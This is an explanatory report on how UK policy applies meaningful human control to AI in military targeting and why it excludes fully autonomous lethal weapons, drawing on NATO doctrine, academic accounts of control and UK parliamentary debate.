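# Meaningful human control over military AI in UK policy: targeting, influence operations and the exclusion of lethal autonomous weapons

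## How does a military choose a target, and where does AI come in?

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be really theirs. The British government applies that standard to artificial intelligence (AI) in its armed forces, and it has a separate policy against developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither commitment is set in statute. Both concern targeting, the command process in which staff choose targets, rank them and decide how to act on each one. Most of this work happens before anyone fires, and most of the AI that British forces want would be used at that stage.

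British forces follow NATO's targeting doctrine, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology. The UK also has its own targeting policy, JSP 900, which the public can read only in part. In *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024), the First-tier Tribunal refused an appeal for the full 2015 edition. The Ministry of Defence's witness said that the policy covers both lethal and non-lethal operations, and that the withheld passages describe tactics and procedures still in use. Any public account of British targeting therefore relies heavily on NATO's doctrine.

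### Effects, domains and means

Targeting starts with an effect, the change a commander wants to bring about, such as destroying a gun, jamming a radar or weakening a belief. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, places effects in physical, virtual and cognitive dimensions. The cognitive dimension covers what people think and how they behave. Forces act in five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. A multi-domain operation combines several of them.

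Kinetic action uses physical force, such as missile strikes and shelling, while non-kinetic action uses other means, such as jamming, cyber operations and messaging. NATO mostly calls these "lethal" and "non-lethal" action.

Doctrine treats a missile, a jammer and a message as alternatives because the commander needs a particular effect and may have several ways to achieve it. Suppose an air-defence radar threatens British aircraft. A missile could destroy it, a jammer could blind it while the aircraft pass, and a message might persuade its crew to switch it off. The options differ in cost, in how long their effects last and in the danger to people living nearby. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a similar example in which a force finds an enemy headquarters close to civilians and might suppress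 it electronically instead of shelling it.

NATO calls this the full-spectrum approach and argues that staffs who plan separately duplicate work or produce effects that cancel each other out. British planners had the idea earlier. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Campaign Execution*, now archived, described full spectrum targeting as understanding an enemy system well enough to choose the most suitable activity against it, lethal or not.

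These categories overlap, though. A bombing can shift local opinion, and a psychological operation can lead to a deadly riot. Practice has also lagged behind theory. In 2021, NATO described the integration of cognitive effects into its targeting as "still in its infancy".

### The six-phase cycle

NATO's joint targeting cycle begins with the commander's intent and objectives. Member governments, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, approve broad sets of targets, and the commander states which effects would serve the campaign and how staff will measure them. AI has its smallest part at this stage. *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2026) lists the problems the ministry wants industry to solve for its programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, and none of them involves software that sets a campaign's aims.

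AI can do far more in the second phase, target development. Analysts study the enemy as a system and look for the parts it cannot work without. They then build a file on each candidate target, recording what it is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. Intelligence staff check the evidence, and a board under the commander, with a legal adviser present, validates or rejects the target.

The number of possible targets makes choosing among them difficult. Tollast and colleagues consider a British force facing a much larger Russian combined arms army. Its staff might have to sort thousands of possible targets across thousands of square kilometres, including 40 to 45 headquarters and, on one recent Russian pattern, 170 drone crews. Many of the targets would be moving, hiding or sending false signals.

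Software can take over much of this searching and sifting. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by the civilian harm monitor Airwars, follows a fictional strike built on technology that Airwars says advanced militaries already use. An algorithm scans satellite images and flags unusual truck traffic at a disused community centre. A language model translates an intercepted text message. Other programs map a man's contacts with enemy soldiers and follow him through hacked street cameras. A scoring system turns the results into a rating of seven out of ten, which is enough to class him as an enemy fighter unless an analyst rejects it. Airwars wrote the story as a warning and describes where each tool goes wrong. For example, translation models miss dialect, and the mapping of contacts produces false positives.

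British requirements are similar in some respects. The UK Ministry of Defence wants software that combines data from every available source, identifies potential targets automatically, presents them to users and ranks them by risk and mission objectives. These are specifications for industry, so they do not show what British units have in service.

Capabilities analysis, the third phase, matches targets to means. Specialists work out which weapon would produce the desired damage, known as weaponeering, and estimate the harm to civilians. The ministry is asking for tools that pair targets with "effectors", meaning anything that can act on them, and that compare kinetic with non-kinetic options. For physical damage, NATO uses an American estimation method in which trained analysts model factors such as the type of weapon, the time of attack and the distance to civilian buildings. NATO has no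 agreed method for estimating the side effects of action in the virtual and cognitive dimensions. More data per target could in theory make estimates of civilian harm more accurate, but Tollast and colleagues call that vision elusive. They also found it unclear when, or whether, forces use the civilian-protection tools that developers can already build into targeting software.

In the fourth phase the commander approves a prioritised list of targets, which is a formal order to subordinate commands to engage them. Software may have proposed the ranking, but the doctrine assigns approval to the commander. The fifth phase covers mission planning and the attack. AI can help by redirecting drones to keep a target in view, predicting enemy movements and sending the most urgent data first when communications are poor.

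In the last stage of the cycle, assessment, staff ask whether the action produced the intended effect, whether it harmed civilians and whether to try again, perhaps by other means. Programs that detect changes in satellite images can compare a site before and after a strike. When the aim is to change minds, NATO advises staff to watch for changes in behaviour, because a new attitude is unlikely to be measurable until people act on it.

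### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

Deliberate targeting deals with known targets that staff have validated in advance, often by days or weeks. They schedule the attack for a set time or hold it on call. This preparation can support very fast operations later. Tollast and colleagues cite reports of nearly 900 American strikes on Iran in the first 12 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and attribute that pace to decades of accumulated data.

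Dynamic targeting covers targets found during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. Staff may have listed the target but not located it, or nobody may have expected it. Some targets are also time-sensitive, meaning the opportunity to hit them is short and the commander may accept more risk to take it. Combat engagement falls outside both categories because troops must act too quickly for either process. NATO's procedures do not limit self-defence.

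For dynamic targets, staff use a faster sequence called F2T2EA: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. NATO's version adds "exploit" before "assess". In a hypothetical case from POST, a ground radar picks up a suspected tank (find). The system tells a commander that a reconnaissance drone is nearby, and the drone confirms the tank's position (fix). Sensors then keep the tank in view (track) while the system matches it to the best weapon within reach (target).

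AI could assist at every point in this example: it could recognise the tank in an image, merge the radar and drone reports, track the vehicle as it moves and recommend the weapon. POST's example ends when a weapon is matched to the tank. In NATO's sequence, the step called "target" also includes checks on civilian harm, the rules governing force and the position of friendly troops, followed by final approval. Forces engage the target only after that approval, and then assess the result. The British programme puts more weight on dynamic targeting, so AI recommendations will matter most where people have the least time to examine them.

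### Law and authority

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks however quickly staff plan them. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If forces are unsure whether a normally civilian object, such as a school, is contributing to military action, they must presume that it is not.

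Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule allows some civilian deaths, so someone with authority has to weigh the risk and accept it.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to protect civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend an attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm looks excessive.

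A program can estimate how many people are inside a building, but deciding whether the risk to them is excessive for the sake of striking a particular command post requires judgement. NATO states that damage estimates should aid the commander's judgement, not replace it.

Commanders also work under instructions that are narrower than the law. In the UK, according to Tollast and colleagues, a Targeting and Effects Directive defines who or what forces may target and who may make which decisions, while rules of engagement set the circumstances in which forces may operate and use their weapons. Permanent manuals support both, and the UK Ministry of Defence (2018) lists them in its doctrine on legal support: JSP 383 on the law of armed conflict, JSP 398 on rules of engagement and JSP 900 on targeting. A no-strike list names places and entities that law or policy protects. A restricted list names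 valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, for example on the time or method of attack.

Authority to approve an attack passes down the chain of command within set limits. A commander may approve certain kinds of target if the expected civilian harm does not exceed a stated level, and must refer all other targets to a higher level of command. In a NATO operation, each country can also veto the use of its own forces.

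For example, the Iraq Inquiry, the official investigation into Britain's part in the 2003 war, described papers that the Defence Secretary, Geoff Hoon, sent to the Attorney General before the invasion. The papers tied how far authority would be delegated to likely civilian casualties, graded low, medium or high. Under the draft directive, authority would run from Hoon through the Chief of the Defence Staff and the senior operational commanders to the officer in charge of the air contingent.

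That arrangement depends on the pace of operations. British ministers and officials grew used to close involvement during the counter-terrorism campaigns of the past two decades, when planned operations might come once every few weeks. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, Tollast and colleagues argue, most decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. The person who accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation could then be a fairly junior officer with a poor connection to headquarters.

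### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an automated attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before the system can carry it out. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it. With humans out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets after activation, and nobody is in a position to intervene. Usage varies, and official texts often leave the phrases undefined.

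The UK Ministry of Defence's requirements for AI in targeting tell companies what to build, but they describe the human role loosely. They keep people in the loop, but describe their part as "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the machine takes the decisions. The drafters probably meant that the software should do the augmenting, since the accompanying scenario has human operators validating the AI's outputs and commanders receiving recommendations.

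A decision support system analyses data and makes recommendations, formally leaving the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Both could use the same recognition software, but they differ in whether a person decides anything between the software identifying a target and the weapon firing. The British government's term "fully autonomous weapon" has a narrower meaning than "autonomous weapon" does here.

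Connections between machines can remove that decision. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates a target a satellite has detected and instantly sends the coordinates to an artillery unit. They count this as a kill chain (the sequence from detection to attack) with no human involved, but that is true only if the gunners fire on whatever coordinates they receive.

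## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

A gunner who fires on every set of coordinates that a drone sends is in the loop, but has little say over what the shells hit. Campaigners added "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude such arrangements. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, introduced the phrase when criticising UK policy.

### Origin of the phrase

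In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons "will always be under human control". The following month Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that would search an area for one type of target and fire based on its own sensor data, without human approval. According to the note, this would be "only a small technical step" and would be lawful if the system assessed the rules of IHL properly.

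Article 36 answered that simply promising human control excludes almost nothing, since somebody will always set some of a weapon's mission parameters. It asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and named three requirements. The people who plan and launch an attack need information about the target area, why each object was suggested as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

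The word "individual" limits what one decision can cover. A single attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh thought about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36 with moving human control to the centre of the debate. Human control was a major theme of the first UN talks on autonomous weapons, held in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Diplomats there have since preferred other terms to "meaningful human control", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the phrase. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, it urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over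 the use of force".

### Moyes's four elements

Article 36 (2016) gave a fuller account in *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control*, which its managing partner, Richard Moyes, prepared for a UN meeting in Geneva. Moyes starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer signal, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any substantial sense. He concludes that some human control is necessary and that it has to reach a threshold.

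Four elements contribute to meaningful human control. First, the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it responds as expected, fails safely and its users can understand it. Second, users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon and the place where it will operate. This includes the weapon's target profiles, which are the sensor patterns that trigger an attack. These patterns may also match objects the commander did not have in mind. Third, a person must make a timely judgement and activate the weapon, and have some means of intervening later if it will operate for a long time. Finally, there must be accountability, which Moyes extends beyond the commander to the people who build and maintain the weapon and those who supply the information.

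Moyes argues that a weapon's predictability depends on where it is used. He concludes that a commander has less control over a weapon that operates independently across a larger area or for a longer time, because people and vehicles come and go in ways nobody could foresee at launch, and the commander's intentions may change. This comparison holds only between environments of equal complexity, since a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

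Moyes's legal argument concerns the word "attack". IHL places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and only people can have such a duty. A machine that applies force to a certain heat pattern is carrying out a process whose legality a commander has already judged. So each attack needs a human judgement and must have some boundary in space and time. Moyes worries that autonomous weapons will stretch that boundary. If one launch decision covers a day of searching for targets across a province, the commander has formally assessed an attack but can have considered very little about any particular road or village.

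He admits that existing law does not define where the boundary lies. A weapon that strikes several fighting vehicles in a small area the commander knows well may be acceptable. But as the vehicles are spread over a larger area that the commander knows less about, the legal assessment at some point becomes unreasonable.

### Three components drawn from weapons in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015) wrote *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They began with weapons that armed forces already had and wanted a definition that soldiers would recognise.

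They use an example that several critics of autonomous weapons had already used. A person sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon but controls nothing that matters. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too distant to see is in a superficially similar position, since everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. But the pilot combines those readings with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and then judges whether to fire.

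Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful human control has three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that control over it is effective.

Horowitz and Scharre largely agree with Moyes but differ on control after launch. Moyes wants a means of intervention for weapons that operate for a long time, whereas they consider a general requirement to be able to abort or redirect a weapon impractical and unprecedented. They also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal principle or a way of designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. In a statement to the UN talks that April, CNAS (2015) added that describing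 how people control existing weapons did not settle whether states should adopt the concept.

### Tracking and tracing

Both accounts list what people need in order to be in control, but neither explains why those things amount to control or what to conclude when only some are present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, took up that problem in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to run into the street to help a stranger, but the phobia stops them from acting on those reasons. Someone under hypnosis or brainwashing may still respond to reasons, but those reasons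 are someone else's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both conditions to it.

Their tracking condition requires the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is what would have happened had things been different, an idea they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, if a commander will not strike when children are near the target, the system would have to register whether children were there and hold back if they were. If the commander's reasons changed, the system's behaviour would have to change with them.

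A good record does not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Researchers then found that it was using the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon could also pass its trials by relying on features of the test site, then fail in battle on different ground.

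Their tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one human involved in its design or use. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does. The analogy is a drunk driver, who may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Similarly, responsibility for a weapon can rest with someone who acted well before the strike.

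One condition can hold without the other. In a case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, programmers know exactly what a weapon can and cannot do but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. If the weapon nevertheless distinguishes tanks from buses reliably in this operation, and would have done so in other traffic and weather, then tracking holds. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use.

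The reverse can happen too. Suppose a commander knows a weapon thoroughly, accepts full responsibility and wants to spare any crew that surrenders. The weapon recognises tanks by their shape and cannot detect surrender, so when a crew climbs out with a white flag, it strikes anyway. Its behaviour can easily be traced back to the commander, but it did not track the commander's reason for holding fire.

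Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike as it happens. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist on that. Others reply that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures before launch already has enough control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance in time and space, but they doubt that procedure is enough. Before launch, a commander would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk of the enemy tampering with its software, and the training of its operators. Requiring a commander to consider these factors does not give them the knowledge to judge them.

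They reach the uncomfortable conclusion that a commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. The concept identifies who is in charge but does not guarantee that they behave well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical study of AI agents in general, takes up a stricter view, in which a system must track the reasons that really count in favour of an action, not just whatever its user wants. On that view, the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition.

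The same study separates near reasons, such as a system's immediate instructions, from distant ones, such as the purpose behind those instructions. A system can follow its instructions faultlessly and still no longer serve their purpose. For example, a munition might keep attacking radars as ordered for hours after the air raid it was meant to protect has been called off. Engineers find it demanding to make systems track even the near reasons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), tracking depends on systems that can perceive their surroundings accurately and pick out the features that matter.

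### Settings that people can check

A crew cannot set a weapon to respond to moral reasons. Much of the work since 2018 has therefore gone into translating that requirement into limits that a crew can set and an inspector can later check, such as a search area and a time limit.

The *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW. It says states should ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself. It also says the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example by learning during the operation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according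 to a UN transcript.

Six parameters cover most of what Moyes, Horowitz and Scharre and the UN drafters have in mind.

Target type is the kind of object that can trigger an attack. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to forbid their use against people. A tank stays military, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. Negotiators had removed a restriction of this kind from the draft, and the ICRC asked them to restore it.

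Moyes's rule uses area and duration, which staff can state as numbers. Cook proposes a similar test of time, geography and "discernment" in *Taming Killer Robots*. A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage a mistaken target profile can cause before a person checks again.

The ability to intervene means that someone can stop the weapon in time. The UN draft does not strictly require this, because it allows timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself. A munition that nobody can recall but that switches itself off after an hour would satisfy that wording.

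*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reports six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team worked out. The paper is not government policy. Three of the dimensions concern users' knowledge: how well they understand the situation, how well they understand the state of the system, and how well they can predict what it will do. Knowledge is harder to measure than the other three dimensions, which are freedom to choose, power to change the system's behaviour and time to use that power. All six are matters of degree. A person who has too little of them exercises "nominal" control, which looks like control on an organisation chart but has no effect on the outcome.

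*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) combines five such measures into a weighted score. Understanding and prediction represent tracking, the ability to audit represents tracing, and override and time represent the chance to intervene. Override carries the most weight. A single score makes systems easy to compare, but it can also hide weaknesses. Unless each measure has its own minimum, a weapon that is very easy to override could score well even if its operators don't know when to override it.

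### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Warships carry rapid-firing guns as a last defence against incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) explains that automatic modes keep a ship from being overwhelmed by several threats at once. A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Some versions need an operator to choose the target, but the one considered here does not. Both the gun and this munition are autonomous weapons. Although the gun's crew can override it, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) counts supervised weapons of that sort as autonomous.

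The figures below are invented for illustration and do not describe any particular weapon.

| Parameter | Ship's close-in gun | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Fast objects flying at the ship | Vehicles that fit a stored profile |
| Area | Within 2 km of the ship, about 13 square km | A box 20 km by 20 km, 400 square km |
| Duration | Switched on while the crew expect an attack | Six hours from launch |
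| Number of engagements | Many | One |
| Ability to intervene | Crew on board can switch it off | Radio link that an enemy may jam |
| Operator's knowledge | Live radar picture of the surrounding sea and air | Intelligence from before launch, and video if the link holds |

Nobody can examine each target before the gun fires, because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second crosses the gun's two-kilometre range in less than seven seconds. Boardman and McNeish give point defence as a case in which live supervision may not be feasible and control has to come earlier. The crew exercise that control when they choose the settings and decide that the surroundings are safe enough to switch the gun on. They can judge this well because the area is small, they can see it, and few civilian objects fly at a warship at the speed of a missile. The conditions will probably still hold when the gun fires.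 If they change, for instance because a friendly helicopter is approaching, the crew can turn the gun off.

The munition fares worse, even though it can strike only once. A vehicle travelling at 40 km an hour can cross the box in 30 minutes, so an operator who knew where every civilian vehicle was at launch would know very little about the traffic five hours later. The stored profile may fit a farm lorry as well as a military one, and if jamming cuts the link, nobody can correct the mistake. In Moyes's terms, the information is out of date before the weapon acts on it. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracking depends entirely on the recognition software, and the operator may have no grounds for relying on it that much.

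The same munition would be judged differently with different settings. If the operator confined it to a two-kilometre square of desert for 20 minutes, allowed it to attack only one model of air-defence vehicle and watched the area through another drone, the decision to launch would settle most of what matters about the strike. A crew that left the gun on automatic in a busy harbour beside an airport would have much less control than the table indicates. Meaningful human control depends on how a weapon is used in each case, so reviewing the hardware alone cannot establish it.

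### Objections and replies

Critics have said from the beginning that the phrase is too vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to settle the problem while leaving everyone free to mean something different by it. Boardman and McNeish report that several states at the UN talks share this concern.

Moyes replied that focusing on the adjective misses the point. He argued that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone specified the elements of control, and that "meaningful" was meant to start that work. Article 36 has called the phrase a "placeholder". Human Rights Watch's January 2026 *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* also said that what the control consists of matters more than the term for it. It objected that the then-latest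 draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft again contained requirements of that kind.

Moyes's reply works well as a defence of a phrase that opens a negotiation, but less well once a government cites the phrase as its standard, because nobody can show that a government has broken a standard with no content. The checklist has removed part of this difficulty. There is now broad agreement on which quantities matter, but there are still no agreed limits on the size of the area or the age of the information. IHL also leaves some limits open, since proportionality has no numerical threshold. *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (Crootof, 2016) calls for at least a lower limit on what the phrase could mean. States still disagree about the phrase's legal force. At the UN talks in September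 2026, according to a UN transcript, Turkey said that references to "control and human judgment" create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control.

A second group of critics complains that the standard rules out weapons nobody objects to. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, said that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that armies have lacked such awareness since they began using catapults, and that even a thrown rock fails the second requirement because it cannot be called back.

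This refutes the 2014 wording but barely affects Moyes's account. He asks for sufficient information, and he ties the need for intervention to how long the weapon operates. A shell lands within a minute or so of firing, on a spot that somebody chose, so there is hardly time for the facts to change. With the munition in the example, they have six hours to change. The opposite method, which treats current practice as the measure of what is acceptable, is also risky. Horowitz and Scharre note that at least 30 countries, including the UK, have supervised defensive systems like the ship's gun and that these have caused little controversy for decades. Article 36 had already warned in 2013 that unless governments define the control that makes such systems acceptable, each new weapon can be presented as a small extension of the last.

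The third objection is that the standard places control at the wrong point. In a ground assault, a senior commander sets the rules of engagement, a local commander authorises the mission and a soldier decides in a fraction of a second whether to shoot. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof has argued that control is spread across the targeting cycle in this way rather than concentrated at the trigger. Boardman and McNeish extend it to the people who write requirements, choose training data and run tests. Armies have experience of organising control that is spread among many people, and *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) finds that ordinary army command procedures already give commanders an acceptable, though not absolute, degree of meaningful control.

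Defenders of the concept disagree about how far knowledge and responsibility can be divided among people. Horowitz and Scharre accept that each person may know only part of the picture and answer only for their own part. Moyes requires that someone have enough of the combined knowledge to make an informed judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. In their example of programmers and commanders, every task is assigned to someone, but no one is in a position to foresee the mistake. An organisation can divide the work of control, but it has to check that at least one person has both the understanding and the responsibility.

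In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the concept of meaningful human control, which they define as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They argue that such control sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy useful and relies on radio links that an enemy will jam. They would instead treat machines more like subordinates under mission command, the practice in which commanders state their purpose and limits and let subordinates choose the method.

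Their criticism applies to constant supervision, which neither Moyes nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. A commander who sets a small area and a short time limit has exercised control in their sense, even if the link then fails. Mission command also depends on things a machine may not be able to supply. Hepworth and colleagues list its principles in several Western armies, along with an earlier assessment of whether machines can meet them. The answer is "Yes and No" for understanding the commander's intent and "No" for mutual trust.

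## What exactly does UK policy exclude?

The British government rules out weapons that operate without appropriate human involvement. Because of how it has defined its terms since 2017, its current policy does not rule out weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Several press reports in 2026 treated the two as the same.

### The older test: understanding intent

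In 2017 the Ministry of Defence's doctrine on unmanned aircraft, Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2, defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent" and can choose a course of action "without depending on human oversight and control". It classed simpler machines as automated, because they follow preset rules and anyone who knows the rules can predict what they will do.

Few machines could pass that test. If a commander ordered a unit to stop the enemy reinforcing a town, a good subordinate would leave a bridge standing once the reinforcements had turned back, or block a second road that the order did not cover. A munition that compares camera images with stored pictures of tanks cannot do either. It would count as automated even if it searched for six hours and attacked with nobody watching. The aircraft described in the ministry's 2011 doctrine note, which would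 search an area and fire based on its own sensor data, would probably also have counted as automated.

Critics therefore said that the ministry had promised not to build something that did not exist. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, Enemark compared the British definition with a broader one that would cover some weapons already in use. He wrote that the British definition seemed to cover only systems under the control of "some highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future". He presumed that ministers were using this definition when they gave assurances that the UK had no lethal autonomous weapons and no plans for any. If so, they could honour those assurances and still buy almost everything that other countries meant by the term.

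### The 2022 statement and its annex

The Ministry of Defence set out the current policy in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a statement on AI across the armed forces. Its annex on lethal autonomous weapons describes autonomy much more modestly than the older doctrine did, as "deciding and acting to accomplish desired goals, within defined parameters". A machine needs acquired knowledge and awareness of a changing situation, but it does not have to understand anyone's intent. A weapon can therefore have some autonomy and still be acceptable, depending on what people do.

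The main text requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The annex calls weapons without such involvement unacceptable and states that the UK has no fully autonomous weapon systems and "no intention of developing them".

That last phrase describes what ministers intended in 2022 and does not bind their successors. The annex is firmer elsewhere, where the ministry opposes creating or using systems that lack "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" and argues that using them could not satisfy the fundamental principles of IHL. Although the annex has "lethal" in its title, these sentences refer to weapon systems in general, so they also apply to a weapon that attacks only radars or empty vehicles.

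The ministry does not rule out AI in weapons, and it prefers to explore ambitious options rather than reject ideas "when they are still on the drawing board". It accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly. Its default is to team people with machines, and it does not assume that more autonomous systems are more capable. Staff are to decide the right degree of autonomy and kind of human control case by case.

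This approach makes a promise about weapons development hard to apply. Whether human involvement is appropriate depends on where and how forces use a weapon, which engineers may not know for years. A project team could build a munition able to search for targets across a whole province without breaking the policy, because a commander might later confine it to one valley.

The Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel included outside critics Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Merel Ekelhof, whose arguments about human control appear in the previous section. According to the ministry, however, the panel played no part in the policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

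Members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign responded jointly to the annex in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the acceptance that there is a line machines should not cross, but complained that the government had given little detail about where the line lies.

### Can setting the parameters count as involvement?

Under the 2022 text, people could be involved either by supervising a weapon as it operates or by choosing its "operational parameters". A crew that sets a weapon's limits, switches it on and does not intervene again may therefore have met the requirement.

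The Ministry of Defence also argues that constant supervision can be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint", and gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons. These travel at least five times as fast as sound, or roughly 1.7 kilometres a second. A ship that detects one 30 kilometres away has less than 18 seconds to identify it, decide what to do, fire and hit it. The ministry concludes that the ship may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react.

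The example is a good one, but it is also the easiest case because, like the ship's gun in the previous section, the system protects a small area that the crew can observe. The wording about parameters is not limited to defensive weapons or to attacks on objects, and it does not specify which parameters a crew should set or how tight they should be. The UN's draft text does at least specify the kinds of limit that states should set.

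The loitering munition from the previous section falls into this gap. Its target profile, search box and six-hour limit are all operational parameters, even though the operator's knowledge of the box goes out of date long before the six hours end. One official could judge this control too weak to be appropriate and another could approve it, both citing the same sentence.

### The Lords ask for a definition

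In *Proceed with Caution*, its report of 1 December 2023, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems found that the lack of an operational definition of autonomous weapons made it harder for the UK to make policy and take a full part in international talks. Other governments had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee saw no good reason why the UK could not do the same. One witness, in evidence published by UK Parliament, had called the UK "a bit of an international outlier" on defining the term, but thought other countries might adopt the idea of context-appropriate involvement if someone worked out what it meant.

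The committee proposed two definitions. A fully autonomous weapon system can "identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" after it is switched on, with no further input from an operator. A partially autonomous system has some decision-making autonomy in critical functions, such as identifying, classifying or engaging targets.

The committee acknowledged that the British formula for human control was hard to define. Whether a weapon met it would depend on the system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and where, when and for how long forces used the weapon. The committee asked the government to build human control into every stage of a weapon's life, especially the selection and attack of targets. It also recommended meaningful human control for every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that the UK deploys. This assumes the UK will deploy some, so the committee was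 not proposing to ban everything its definitions covered.

In February 2024, the Ministry of Defence refused to adopt any "official or operative definition" of autonomous weapons in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It argued mainly that people tend to treat an official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, and that this would threaten British defence interests at a time of Russian aggression. The ministry accepted that the committee did not intend this.

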